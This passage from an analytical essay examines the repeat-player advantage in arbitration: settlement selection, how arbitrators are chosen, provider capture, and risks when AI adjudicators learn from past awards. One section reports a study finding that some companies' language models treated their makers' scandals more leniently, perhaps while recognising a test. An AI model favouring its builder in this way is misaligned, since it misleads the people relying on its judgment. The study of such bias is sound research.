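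Chanrasekhar and Horton concluded that a company's characteristics matter more than the experience it gains. Any advantage repeat players have probably comes from "company-specific characteristics", according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Chanrasekhar & Horton paper examines the source of the repeat player effect*. The full text is a preliminary draft from 2019, so the general conclusion is safer to rely on than any particular estimate. If that conclusion is right, it counts against the earlier suggestion that the heaviest users were getting better at arbitration between 2010 and 2013.

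Chandrasekher and Horton acknowledge two ways experience could still matter. Their data begin in 2010, and many of the companies had started arbitrating long before. If a company learned most of what it needed from its first fifty cases, all in 2005, the method would treat that knowledge as a fixed characteristic of the company. The data also do not identify the companies' law firms. A company new to arbitration can gain the benefit of experience by hiring lawyers who have arbitrated hundreds of times.

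"Company-specific" is also a broad category. It could include favour, because an arbitrator who hopes for work from a famous bank has a reason to please it in its first case. It could also include case selection, if a company has a policy of settling strong claims and keeps it for years. The study is therefore decent evidence against gradual learning during the period, but it does not distinguish between the other three explanations.

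The distinction between resources and experience matters for AI adjudicators because a new system makes some experience obsolete. Knowing which retired judge dislikes late evidence is little help if software drafts the award, but a company's money, records and in-house lawyers remain as useful as before.

### Whether courts show the same gap

Even a perfect measurement of the repeat-player advantage in arbitration would not show that arbitration causes it. In a 2017 article in the *Harvard Negotiation Law Review*, the law professor Stephen Ware argued that companies that litigate often may outperform other companies in court by as much or more. He looked for published studies of that gap in court and found none. Until someone measures it, he thinks, the gap in arbitration has little relevance to the debate over arbitration clauses.

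The objection is a good one, because Galanter developed his theory to explain courts and most of the advantages he lists do not depend on arbitration.

Ware found one study, by Christopher Drahozal and Samantha Zyontz, that compared similar consumer cases in court and arbitration. It covered debt claims that businesses brought against consumers. In court, creditors won some relief at least as often as in arbitration, and those who won recovered at least as large a share of what they had asked for. The proportion of consumers who responded to the claim did not differ systematically between the two.

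These results are evidence against the view that arbitration is especially harsh on debtors. They do not answer Ware's own question, though, because they compare courts with arbitration, not frequent creditors with infrequent ones. They also leave out claims that consumers bring against companies.

*Privatized Justice* (Wintman, 2021), an undergraduate thesis on AAA employment cases from 2012 to 2018, found that the largest and most experienced employers had a significant advantage. It found no evidence that this advantage was unique to arbitration, but all the cases came from the AAA, so this is only weak evidence about what happens in court.

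Outcomes in arbitration and court are hard to compare properly because nobody assigns disputes to the two forums at random. The company decides whether to write an arbitration clause and whether to invoke it, the consumer decides whether to bring a claim, and both decide whether to settle. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2013 that it would consider comparing outcomes, but its 2015 report did not attempt it. Researchers could give the same invented case to arbitrators and judges, but Ware doubts that people who know a case is invented would decide it as they would a real one.

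In *Mandatory Arbitration and Fairness*, Schwartz (2009) argues that critics of arbitration should not have to wait for this evidence. He thinks a definitive answer could be years away and may be unattainable, and that defenders of mandatory arbitration should bear the burden of proof. The disagreement is partly about what to do under uncertainty, which better statistics would not settle.

Ware's objection matters a great deal to anyone choosing between arbitration and court. It matters less for deciding whether an advantage is unearned, because a company could have the same unearned advantage in both forums. It also matters less when an AI adjudicator replaces a human arbitrator, because the natural comparison is then with human arbitration.

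### How settlement changes the win rate

In both Colvin's employment data and Horton and Chandrasekher's consumer data, fewer than a third of cases ended in an award. The rest settled or ended another way. If those cases differed from the ones that arbitrators decided, win rates could be misleading even if every arbitrator were fair.

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, offered a theory of which cases settle. They placed disputes along a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. In negligence cases, very careful defendants are at one end and very careless ones at the other, with the standard in between. Both sides know the standard, but each estimates with some error where their case falls.

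The two sides go to a hearing only if they disagree enough about who will win. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), give the condition as:

P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

P_p is the claimant's estimate of the claimant's chance of winning, and P_d is the defendant's estimate of the same chance. C is the two sides' combined cost of a hearing, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the amount at stake. If a hearing over a $30,000 claim would cost the two sides $6,000 more in total than settling, they will settle unless the claimant's estimate is more than 6,000 / 30,000, or 20 percentage points, above the defendant's.

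Close cases are more likely than clear ones to reach a decision, because the same disagreement about the facts creates a larger gap between the two sides' estimates of the claimant's chance of winning. Suppose the claimant thinks the case falls exactly on the legal standard, which means a 50% chance of winning. The defendant thinks the case is weaker by one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical error, and puts the chance at 16%. Their estimates are 34 points apart, so they go to a hearing. Now suppose the claimant thinks the case falls two standard deviations short of the standard, and the defendant again thinks it is one standard deviation weaker. Their estimates are now about 2% and 0.1%, only two points apart, so they have no reason to pay for a hearing.

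Priest and Klein also predicted that, as the parties' estimates become more accurate, claimants will win about half of the decided cases, provided both sides have the same amount at stake. This became the paper's most famous claim, but Klerman and Lee report that nearly all the studies testing for a 50% win rate have found a different rate. Priest and Klein's more basic point, that decided cases are not a random sample of disputes, holds in nearly every later model and in most of the data.

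### A worked example

To see how large the effect can be, suppose a company faces 100 claims. Fifty are strong, with an 80% chance of success before an unbiased arbitrator, and fifty are weak, with a 10% chance.

If the company settles none of them, claimants can expect to win 40 of the strong claims and 5 of the weak ones, so the company loses 45% of its cases. If it settles 40 of the strong claims, the arbitrator decides the other 10 along with all 50 weak ones. Claimants can now expect to win 8 of the strong claims and 5 of the weak ones, so the company loses 13 of 60 cases, or 22%, before the same unbiased arbitrator.

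The table adds two other settlement policies.

| Claims settled | Strong claims decided | Weak claims decided | Expected claimant wins | Claimant win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 45 | 45% |
| 40 strong | 10 | 50 | 13 | 22% |
| 25 strong, 10 weak | 25 | 40 | 24 | 37% |
| 40 weak | 50 | 10 | 41 | 68% |

The fall from 45% to 22% doesn't necessarily cost claimants any money. Suppose each claim is for $10,000 and the company settles the 40 strong ones for $8,000 each, their expected value. It pays $320,000 in settlements and an expected $130,000 in awards, a total of $450,000. If it settled none of them, it would expect to pay 45 awards of $10,000, also a total of $450,000.

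But if claimants are short of money and accept $3,500 each, the company pays only $270,000. The win rate is still 22%. A study of awards would miss the company's extra gain because all of it comes from the settlements.

Settlement can also hide an arbitrator's bias. Suppose the arbitrator favours the company, so that strong claims succeed only 60% of the time. The company settles 30 of the weak claims because defending them would cost more than they are worth. Claimants can then expect to win 30 of the 50 strong claims and 2 of the 20 remaining weak ones, or 46% of decided cases. The rate would be almost the same if the arbitrator were unbiased and the company settled nothing.

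### Which claims settle

A repeat player is well placed to identify and settle the strong claims against it because it has the records, can find out what its staff did, and has seen similar claims before. In one standard model that Klerman and Lee describe, the defendant knows how strong the case is and the claimant does not. The claimant makes a single settlement offer. Defendants who expect to lose tend to accept it, and those who expect to win refuse, so claimants win a smaller share of the decided cases than they would if every case were decided.

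The best direct evidence comes from medical malpractice. David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts review the files of both settled and litigated claims. Klerman and Lee report that 10% of the claims involving a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those without one. Many of the good claims apparently settled, much as in the example.

In other settings, the selection of cases through settlement does not always make defendants look more successful. Klerman studied private criminal prosecutions in the thirteenth century, when judges for a time took jury verdicts even in cases that the parties had already settled. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the cases that had not settled and 37% in those that had, so the weaker cases there tended to settle. A study of confidential records from New York City lawsuits found hardly any difference between the average settlement and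 the expected value of going to trial.

Stakes may also matter. A company facing hundreds of similar claims may fight one harder than the sum involved would justify, to avoid encouraging the rest. Priest and Klein predicted that claimants would win less often when the defendant has more to lose. One study tested this across various types of court case and found a difference of only 3.8%, which was of borderline statistical significance.

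Selection could easily account for a substantial share of the repeat-player advantage, but probably not all of it. The example's drop from 45% to 22% is close to the raw gap in AAA consumer cases, where consumers won 48% of the time against one-shot companies and 25% against repeat players. But to produce that drop, the company had to settle four-fifths of the strong claims and none of the weak ones. With the less precise sorting in the table's third row, the rate fell only to 37%. One-shot companies settle claims too, so for selection to explain the whole gap, repeat players would have to be considerably better at picking out the strong ones.

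Dismissal, like settlement, filters out cases. Wintman found that AAA arbitrators were increasingly dismissing employees' cases before a full hearing. A researcher who leaves out those dismissals will overstate how often employees win. Cases removed by settlement, dismissal or any other filter are also missing from the awards on which an operator might later train an AI adjudicator.

### How arbitrators' training affects the advantage

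Skill and experience help a party more in some hearings than in others. In *The devil is in the details*, Talesh and Alter (2020) compared lemon law hearings in California and Vermont, which have similar laws but very different forums. These laws entitle a buyer to a refund or a replacement if the manufacturer repeatedly fails to fix a seriously defective car. The sample contained 16 hearings from California and 41 from Vermont, and only one consumer had a lawyer. The manufacturers sent paid representatives who had been through many hearings and often knew a lot about cars.

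In California, manufacturers fund the scheme and outside organisations run it. A single arbitrator, usually with no background in cars, decides each case. Trainers tell arbitrators to stay passive, because asking a consumer how a defect affects the use of the car would amount to making the consumer's case. In Vermont, the state runs the scheme, and cases go to a board of three citizens, a car dealer and a technical expert. The board members receive little formal training and question both sides freely.

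One California consumer complained that a faulty relay made the car unsafe. The manufacturer's representative replied that the relay had no effect on safety, but later admitted to being unsure what it did. Neither the consumer nor the arbitrator asked how the representative could then know it was safe. The Vermont board routinely asked questions like this. When a manufacturer said it was fairly confident about a repair, the technical expert pointed out that the car had come back a day later.

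California's trainers also discouraged arbitrators from calling independent experts, saying this caused delay. Arbitrators with a technical question sometimes asked the manufacturer's representative instead. One asked whether a particular type of oil could affect the oil gauge.

The training also changed the law that arbitrators applied. California's manuals included only selected statutes and cases, and arbitrators were not allowed to do their own legal research. Under the statute, a defect counts if it substantially impairs the car's use, value or safety "to the buyer", but the trainers left out those three words. They also taught arbitrators that they could order another repair, which manufacturers often requested, even when the consumer already qualified for a refund.

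Talesh had earlier found that consumers won a refund or replacement twice as often in Vermont. Talesh and Alter do not conclude that training and design caused the difference, since the cases or the local cultures may also have differed. Because the manufacturers were repeat players in both states, the study can't show how one-shot companies would have fared. It does show in detail how an arbitrator who is trying to be fair can leave a repeat player's advantage intact.

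A manufacturer could reasonably call Vermont's approach favouritism. The board let one consumer go ahead without bringing the car, which broke a rule, but refused a manufacturer its final repair attempt because the manufacturer had failed to give notice. Talesh and Alter think it is arguably appropriate to hold the experienced party to a higher standard.

Designers of AI adjudicators face similar choices. A system that rules only on what the parties upload will reward the party that knows what to upload, while one that asks about gaps in the evidence could do some of the Vermont board's work. If an AI adjudicator's instructions omitted part of a legal test, as California's training did, it could make the same mistake in every case.

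### What would show that an advantage is unearned

To call an advantage unearned, a researcher has to show that claimants with equally good claims do worse against repeat players than against one-shot companies. One way is to have experts rate a sample of claims without knowing how each one ended or how often the company arbitrates. If claims rated equally strong succeeded 80% of the time against one-shot companies and 60% against repeat players, merit would not explain the difference.

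The sample would have to include settled, withdrawn and dismissed claims, along with the sums paid. Otherwise the study would miss a company that loses in arbitration as often as it should but settles good claims for very little. Even with those claims, the sample would leave out people who never filed one.

The experts would also need to look beyond the arguments each side made. The California consumer with the faulty relay may have had a good case that looked weak in the written record because nobody asked the obvious question. Experts who saw only that record would think the manufacturer had the better case when it had only argued more skillfully.

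Finding the cause of the advantage is a separate task. A researcher would need to compare arbitrators with decision-makers who do not depend on the parties for work before blaming arbitrators' financial interests, and would need the court comparison that Ware asks for before blaming arbitration itself. An advantage can be unearned even if neither is to blame. But measuring an unearned advantage requires the case files, which the parties and arbitration providers hold and which California's disclosure law does not make public.

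## Who picks the arbitrator, and who picks the AI

Many arbitration providers let both sides reject some of the proposed arbitrators. This can protect consumers from arbitrators who favour companies only if consumers know whom to reject. The best evidence on whether they do comes from disputes between American investors and their brokers, where researchers can read the awards and have seen some of the lists the parties chose from.

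### How brokerage firms get friendlier arbitrators

Almost every American brokerage contract requires customers to arbitrate disputes at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA keeps a roster of more than 7,000 arbitrators. For a claim over $100,000, it generally appoints three of them, each from a separate list that a computer draws at random. Under rules that took effect in 2007, each list had ten names, and each side could strike up to four and rank the rest. FINRA then added the two sides' rankings and appointed the arbitrator with the best combined rank.

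Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied about 5,000 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019. They first measured how generous each arbitrator was compared with others in the same place and period, adjusting for the allegations, the financial product, the complexity of the case and the adviser's record. These facts explained 19% of the variation in awards, and adding the arbitrator's identity raised this to 55%.

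About half of that rise is due to chance. Many arbitrators decided only a few cases, so some will look generous by luck. When the researchers assigned arbitrators to cases at random, the figure still rose to 37%. After correcting for this, they estimated that an arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry than average awards 14 percentage points less of the claim. On the median claim of $240,000, that is $33,600 less.

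For 536 cases, the researchers also had the full lists of candidates. Arbitrators whose awards were below average were about 50% more likely to be chosen than those whose awards were above average. The comparison is between candidates on the same random list for the same case, so differences between cases can't easily explain the gap. If customers and firms had been equally well informed, each side would have struck the other's favourites, and leaning toward the industry would not have helped an arbitrator get work.

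The firms' advantage seems to come from knowing more about the arbitrators. Customers who hired a lawyer specialising in these disputes got arbitrators who awarded about 8 points more than those of customers with no lawyer. After FINRA capped the previously unlimited strikes in 2007, the firms' advantage fell by more than half. Firms reportedly keep private lists of arbitrators to strike. Customers could in principle compile their own, because FINRA supplies the case numbers of each arbitrator's past awards, but few would read all those awards for a single dispute.

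Egan and colleagues found only modest evidence that experienced firms choose arbitrators better than inexperienced ones. Striking arbitrators is therefore mainly an advantage that firms have over customers. It would not by itself explain why the heaviest users of AAA arbitration did so much better than other companies.

### Why more choice and higher pay can hurt consumers

Suppose the five arbitrators on a list would award 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of a claim. If the provider picks one at random, the customer can expect 50%. If each side first strikes one name and both know what each arbitrator would award, the firm strikes the 70% arbitrator, the customer strikes the 30% one, and the expected award stays at 50%. But if only the firm knows, the customer strikes one of the other four at random, and the expected award falls to 45%. It falls further if each side gets more strikes.

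| Strikes for each side | Expected award if both sides are informed | Expected award if only the firm is informed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 50% | 45% |
| Two | 50% | 40% |

Striking also affects how arbitrators decide, because they earn a fee only if they get the case. The arbitrator who would award 70% never gets any work and has a reason to become less generous. Egan and colleagues write an arbitrator's expected payoff as:

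Γ × (fee − θ|a − b|)

Γ is the chance of being chosen, a is the share of the claim the arbitrator awards, and b is the share the arbitrator thinks is fair. θ measures how much the arbitrator minds departing from a fair award. If θ were zero, arbitrators would undercut one another until they all gave the lowest award possible. To estimate θ, the researchers used the 2007 limit on strikes, after which awards rose by about five percentage points. Their estimate implies that an arbitrator would cut an award by one percentage point for an extra $100 of income.

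In their model, choosing arbitrators without any input from the parties would raise awards by an average of 8% of the claim, or $60,000. About 60% of the increase comes from removing the firms' advantage in striking candidates, and 40% from ending arbitrators' competition to be chosen. That competition would hurt even a customer who knew every arbitrator's record, because it makes the whole roster less generous. Some very large claims raise the $60,000 average, and 8% of the median claim is about $19,000.

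Regulators have considered raising arbitrators' pay to help consumers. In the model, doubling it lowers the average award by $45,000. A higher fee makes each appointment more valuable, and arbitrators can improve their chances of being chosen only by pleasing the firms, since consumers strike arbitrators at random. If consumers were as well informed as firms, higher pay would help them, because an arbitrator would have to avoid offending either side. Egan and colleagues suggest that weaker financial incentives, perhaps with a flat wage, could make arbitrators favor the industry less.

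The finding about which arbitrators the parties choose comes fairly directly from the data, but the dollar figures depend on the model because nobody can observe what arbitrators privately think is fair. The researchers also assumed that customers know nothing about arbitrators' leanings, although some customers hire lawyers who do. When the researchers varied their assumption about how much arbitrators value the fee, they got similar results.

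The industry usually objects that a system friendlier to consumers would attract frivolous claims. Egan and colleagues estimate that a weak claim is worth only about $2,150 on average, which leaves little after the costs of bringing it. A friendlier system would raise that value, but it would also raise the value of good claims that customers now abandon.

### When one AI replaces the roster

If a single AI adjudicator heard every case, there would be no names to strike and no arbitrators competing for fees. Both parts of the firms' advantage in the model would disappear, although a system trained on past awards might still reproduce the lower amounts that this advantage produced. Some of the old incentive could survive in a system like the AAA's if the parties had a say in which human arbitrator reviews the draft.

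Someone still has to choose the AI, and that choice affects every case. An AI one standard deviation more favorable to the industry than the average arbitrator would cost customers 14% of their claims in every dispute, more than the 8% they lose because the parties help to choose arbitrators.

An AI could also be consistent and still unfair. In disputes between unions and employers, where both sides know the arbitrators, economists have found that the choice of arbitrator makes little difference to the outcome. They usually take this as a good sign, since it suggests that the parties have rejected arbitrators who favour one side. But Egan and colleagues point out that the choice would also make no difference if all the arbitrators favoured firms as much as they could.

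The company that writes the contract chooses the arbitration provider, and it can add or drop the arbitration requirement later. In August 2026, Amazon reinstated binding arbitration for its American customers and barred them from bringing class actions (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon reinstates binding arbitration, bars class-action lawsuits*). The provider would normally choose the AI model, but a contract could specify one, and the model's builder decides when to release a new version. A customer can influence these choices only by refusing the contract.

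### The same disputes before different models

The choice of model can affect how often consumers win. In the Kleros team's experiment with 99 of Lemon's customer disputes, consumers won 14% of cases with Claude Opus 4.7, but only 3% with ChatGPT 5.5 and 5% with the newer Claude Opus 4.8.

The two versions of Claude disagreed on 11 of the 99 cases, and ten of the eleven changes favoured Lemon. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. An operator installing an update might still consider agreement on the other 88 cases good enough.

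One of the ten was the dispute over a $60 charge on a long-unused card. The customer pointed out that Lemon had produced no evidence that anyone had authenticated the payment. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong sign of fraud. Opus 4.8 also found Lemon's defence weak, but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim and that a data breach at another company was a more likely explanation than a failure by Lemon.

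A lawyer could defend either decision. The stricter approach to proof applies equally to every customer, but it helps the party with more records, which is usually the company.

The experiment was small and had no agreed correct answers. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog post also does not report how often the same version changes its answer when it decides a case twice, so some of the eleven changes may be random. Lemon was a party to every dispute, so the results can't show whether any model treats repeat players better than one-shot companies.

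Even so, the Kleros team points out that a company has an obvious reason to name a particular model version in its contracts if it knows that version tends to rule in its favour. The team suggests adapting some safeguards from human arbitration. Providers could keep lists of approved models, disclose which version decided a case, let parties object to a model, and have several models vote.

The brokerage evidence is a reason not to let the parties choose a model from an approved list. Lemon could run hundreds of old disputes through each model before deciding which to strike, while a customer with a $60 claim would have to guess. Drawing a model at random would avoid this problem.

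Voting would have helped Lemon's customers very little. If ChatGPT and the two versions of Claude had decided each case by majority vote, consumers would have won between four and seven of the 99. Both versions of Claude sided with the consumer in only four cases, and ChatGPT did so in three, so its votes could have added at most three more wins. A majority vote can cancel out one model's peculiarities, but not a leaning that most of the models share.

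### Providers that depend on companies for their cases

An arbitration provider could use its rules, its roster of arbitrators or its choice of AI model to favour the companies that send it cases. The best-known such accusations concern the National Arbitration Forum, a for-profit provider in Minnesota that many credit-card lenders named in their contracts. Lenders used it mainly to collect debts, and in 2006 it handled more than 200,000 consumer collection claims. Elizabeth Bartholet, a Harvard law professor who worked as one of its arbitrators, said that a credit-card company had her removed from its other cases after she made an award against the company.

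In July 2009, Minnesota's attorney general sued the Forum for allegedly hiding its ties to the debt-collection industry. According to the complaint, an investment group had stakes in both the Forum and a large debt-collection business. Within a week, the Forum agreed to stop taking new consumer disputes, without admitting wrongdoing.

Because the case settled, no court decided whether the Forum's awards were biased. Lenders won the great majority of them, but many borrowers never responded, and many presumably owed the money. An attorney general who could investigate the Forum's finances ended the arrangement after competition from other providers and court review of individual awards had failed to do so.

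New York's attorney general made similar allegations in June 2026 against an online platform that Newsday identified as Rapid Ruling. The platform hears disputes over merchant cash advances, in which a small business receives a lump sum in return for part of its future sales. Orrick's *New York attorney general alleges arbitration platform ‘secretly collaborated’* (2026) summarises the petition, which alleges that a finance company helped write rules that shortened the businesses' deadlines and limited their access to evidence. The petition also alleges that the platform gave its arbitrators sample awards that favoured finance companies.

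The petition alleges that over the platform's first three years, businesses failed to contest more than 97% of cases, and that only one business won a contested case, because of a filing error. These allegations are unproven. Law360's *RapidRuling Says NYAG's Fraud Suit Belongs In Federal Court* reports that the platform has moved the case to federal court, arguing that it raises questions about the Federal Arbitration Act.

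The alleged sample awards are relevant to AI because giving a language model examples is a standard way to instruct it. A human arbitrator who receives one-sided examples may object or tell someone. A provider that put the same examples in a model's instructions would not face that risk from the model, although its own engineers might object.

Domain name disputes make it easier to compare providers because all of them apply the same policy. Since 1999, a trademark owner who believes someone has registered a domain name in bad faith has been able to file a complaint with any of several approved providers, and the owner alone chooses which one. Michael Geist compared the providers' decisions in *Fair.com?* (2001). Trademark owners won about 82% of cases at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, and 83% at the National Arbitration Forum, but only 63% at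 eResolution, a smaller provider. WIPO and the Forum together received more than 90% of the cases, and eResolution closed later in 2001.

We would expect this pattern if providers compete for cases by favouring the party that chooses them, but case selection could also produce it. Trademark owners with clear-cut claims may have preferred the better-known providers, or domain owners may have failed to respond more often in those providers' cases.

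Geist also found that trademark owners won 83% of cases before a single panellist appointed by the provider, and 60% before panels of three, which the parties helped to choose. Again, the cases probably differed, since a domain owner who pays for a larger panel is likely to have a better defence than one who never replies.

### Stephens v. American Arbitration Association

Consumers have accused the AAA of competing for companies' business in much the same way. In May 2025, four consumers filed *Stephens v. American Arbitration Association*, a proposed class action in federal court in Arizona. Their contracts named the AAA as the only place to resolve a dispute. According to Public Citizen's *Consumers’ antitrust and unfair competition suit against AAA to go ahead*, they allege that the AAA attracts companies with favourable rules and results, biased arbitrators and below-market prices.

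The plaintiffs say that consumers filed 94% of their arbitrations with the AAA between 2010 and 2024 and 5% with its rival JAMS, according to Public Citizen's *Federal court denies AAA’s motion to dismiss claim*. They also say that consumers succeed in 27% of arbitrations at the AAA and 40% at JAMS. They allege that in all the cases consumers filed in West Virginia, arbitrators awarded consumers a total of $5,915 after final hearings and businesses $60,840, according to the opening of the complaint in Transnational Dispute Management's *Stephens v American Arbitration Association Incorporated* (2025).

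JAMS and the AAA may hear different kinds of dispute, which weakens the comparison between them. Chandrasekher and Horton's data for 2010 to 2016 also show the opposite pattern, with consumers winning more often at the AAA than at JAMS against both one-shot companies and repeat players. The plaintiffs may be using a different period or definition of success.

The plaintiffs also object to the AAA's "ultra-low hard caps on pay" for arbitrators, a phrase that Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Hit With Antitrust Claims* (2025) quotes from the complaint. They argue that underpaying arbitrators makes the process worse. Low pay could well discourage good arbitrators or careful work, but the brokerage model suggests that low pay also gives arbitrators less reason to please companies. The model does not cover the quality of arbitrators' work, so it can't show which effect is larger.

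According to Law360's *Stephens v. American Arbitration Association Incorporated*, the AAA asked the court to dismiss the case in July 2025, arguing that the plaintiffs had not come close to a valid claim of predatory pricing. The AAA also denied having monopoly power, saying that consumers have many formal and informal ways to resolve disputes, and questioned whether consumer arbitration is a separate market.

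Judge John Tuchi refused to dismiss the case on 31 March 2026. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Tuchi decided that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged monopoly power, and that the AAA's alleged use of exclusive clauses could count as anticompetitive conduct. He rejected the AAA's argument that it had arbitral immunity from these claims. That immunity protects arbitrators and providers from suits over their work on cases. He also allowed state-law claims of unfair and deceptive practices to proceed. He did not find that the AAA holds a monopoly or that its arbitrators are biased.

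In April, the AAA asked the court to reconsider, warning of "massive risks" to millions of customer contracts if antitrust claims could rest on the template arbitration clauses on its website. Law360 reported that by mid-November 2026 the AAA had again asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs want to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into.

If the case continues, the plaintiffs may obtain internal documents about how the AAA attracts companies, which would be better evidence of capture than win rates. If courts accept the AAA's latest argument, a provider of AI adjudication could offer companies both a template clause and an AI system, and then say that the companies alone are responsible for imposing them on consumers.

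### When the model's builder is a party

An AI adjudicator may run on a model built by one of the parties to the dispute. The AAA's AI arbitrator runs on OpenAI models. If OpenAI and a contractor disagreed about the bill for a data centre and both agreed to use the AI arbitrator, a model made by OpenAI would draft the award.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models are lenient toward the companies that built them. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. The questions followed 25 templates, and some asked how a story reflected on the company or its chief executive. Other models then graded how favourable each answer was.

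Finke and Casper estimated how much more favourably each company's models discussed its own bad news than other companies' bad news. They adjusted for how bad each company's scandals were and how favourable each model was to companies in general. On their scale, 0 means even treatment, and 1 would mean that a model was always as favourable as possible to its maker and as unfavourable as possible to everyone else. The estimates were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. They found no evidence of partiality in models from Alibaba, Meta and Google.

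The study does not show why some models were partial. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, or the training data might have happened to include flattering material. Finke and Casper also consider that a model might have developed the tendency without any such cause in its training.

Discussing a news story is different from deciding a dispute on evidence from both sides, so we can't use these numbers to predict how often a builder would win. Among the four companies whose models were partial, the newest models were the least partial. They may have improved, or they may have been better at recognising a test. Finke and Casper also found no partiality in the models that graded the answers. This is only mildly reassuring, because the graders did not know which company's model had written an answer, while an AI adjudicator would see the parties' names throughout the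 case file.

In the simplest case, where the company that built the model is a party to the dispute, the operator could use another company's model, much as a human arbitrator with a stake in one side should step aside. It would be harder to decide when to switch models in disputes that involve the builder's investors or largest customers, and the study did not test for bias in their favor.

### Whether a non-profit provider would have less reason to favour companies

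Supporters of the AAA, a non-profit organisation, could reasonably argue that an AI adjudicator it ran would be less open to influence than human arbitrators. If a non-profit provider charged the same fee for every case, whoever won, and used one AI model that anyone could test, no arbitrator's income would depend on pleasing the firms. That dependence accounts for 40% of the cost to consumers in the brokerage model. Consumer groups and claimants' lawyers could study the AI model, whereas today firms know much more than customers about individual arbitrators. A provider that wanted to favour companies would have to change the AI model or its instructions, and its engineers would probably know.

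Some of the AAA's conduct fits this argument. Its May 2025 consumer rules give consumers several ways to avoid an arbitration clause and go to court, sometimes with a class action, according to the National Consumer Law Center's guide *Using the AAA’s Rules to Defeat Arbitration Requirements*. A provider that cared only about pleasing companies would probably not adopt such rules.

But a fixed fee removes only the incentive to favour one side in a particular case. The provider's income still depends on how many cases companies choose to send it. Non-profit status may not help much either. In Geist's figures, trademark owners did about as well at WIPO, a public agency, as at the for-profit National Arbitration Forum. They may have deserved to win at both, but the figures contain no evidence that the public agency was more willing to rule against the party that had chosen it.

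The pressure on a provider also depends on how easily companies can switch to another. A provider that handles nearly all consumer cases has less need to compete for them, so concentration could protect one-shot parties in this respect. AI may weaken that protection by making it cheaper to start a rival, since a new provider can rent a model instead of recruiting hundreds of arbitrators. Fortuna, the start-up behind Arbitrus.ai, already offers to train its models to suit a client's preferences. If companies come to expect this, a non-profit that refuses could lose much of its caseload.

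## What a system learns from past awards

An operator that wants to be fair can still end up with a biased AI adjudicator if the system learns from past awards. If human arbitrators gave repeat players an unearned advantage, a system that imitates them well will do the same.

Nobody outside the AAA can check whether the 1,500 construction awards behind its AI arbitrator contain a repeat-player advantage. The question will matter more if the tool reaches consumer and employment cases, as the AAA expects it eventually will, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). The obvious training material would be awards like the ones Colvin, Horton and Chandrasekher studied, in which the heaviest users of arbitration did much better than other companies. But documents-only construction cases form an unusually tidy collection, and a Law360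 article (2025) describes the search for similar collections as an obstacle to expansion.

Past awards could also be biased against repeat players. *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Er, Smiley and colleagues, 2025) collects lawyers' comments. In one, Daniel Guadalupe wonders whether AI awards will copy a tendency to favour homeowners over contractors, since consumer-fraud laws are so widespread. The contractor is usually the repeat player in those disputes.

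### How past outcomes enter a system

The most direct way to build a system from past awards is to train a model on them. Engineers give the model the documents from an old case and adjust its numerical weights so that the actual award becomes a more likely answer. They repeat this for hundreds or thousands of cases. The model comes to rely on anything in the documents that helps predict the award, whether or not a lawyer would consider it relevant.

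How much law a model can learn from past awards depends on how much the arbitrators explained. The lawyers Albert Bates and Zachary Torres-Fowler say in Er and colleagues that awards in documents-only construction cases are "skeletal" compared with fully reasoned ones. If an award gives only the winner and the sum, a pattern such as "this kind of company usually wins" may fit the results as well as any legal rule. Bates and Torres-Fowler also report that the AAA used the case files from about 1,400 disputes. Those files should help, because they contain the evidence as well as the result.

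An operator can also leave the model unchanged and use search software to find the old awards that most resemble each new dispute. The software adds these awards to the model's instructions as examples, so the choice of examples can bias the decision. A dispute with a large lender will closely resemble that lender's earlier disputes, because the contract and most of the paperwork are the same. The model might process ten of the lender's previous wins before the customer's claim. But the operator can record which awards the software found and delete any that turn out to be wrong, which is much easier than removing one award's influence from a model's weights.

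Experts can turn past awards into written guidance. Bridget McCormack, the AAA's president, explained in The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges* that the AAA's agents work from a handbook its staff built using old cases and help from construction arbitrators. The AAA's handbooks include arbitrators' descriptions of how they evaluate different parts of a case, according to Lauren Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, also in The Verge.

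Guidance like this is unlikely to reproduce a ten-point gap in win rates, because nobody would write down a rule that banks should win more often. But it could still contain sensible rules that help repeat players in practice. For example, an arbitrator might advise giving little weight to a change in the work that nobody confirmed in writing, which favours firms with staff to handle the paperwork. Critics who obtained a copy of the handbook could at least read such rules and argue against them.

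Bias can also come from the general text used to train the underlying model. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises a system trained on construction awards, "not generic legal text", but the system runs on OpenAI models that learned from an enormous amount of general text before the AAA adapted them. The AAA did not choose that text and can't edit it. Some biases may not come from the training text. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites research in which models preferred writing by language models to writing by people, a preference they are unlikely to have copied from their training data.

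### Recognising a repeat player without its name

Removing the parties' names from old awards may not stop a model from learning that a particular bank usually wins, because the case files contain many other clues to the bank's identity. A large lender uses the same agreement with every customer, so the same arbitration clause and late-fee wording appear in all its disputes. It tends to hire the same law firms, whose briefs follow the same outline. Its evidence comes from the same software, with the same account codes and the same sworn statement from a records manager.

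A single clue in a contract can be enough for a model to identify a repeat player without the company's name. Suppose a model learns from 200 cases, half of them against repeat players, and a certain sentence appears in 90% of the repeat players' contracts and 5% of the others. The sentence then appears in 95 cases, and 90 of those involve a repeat player. With two or three such clues, removing the name makes almost no difference.

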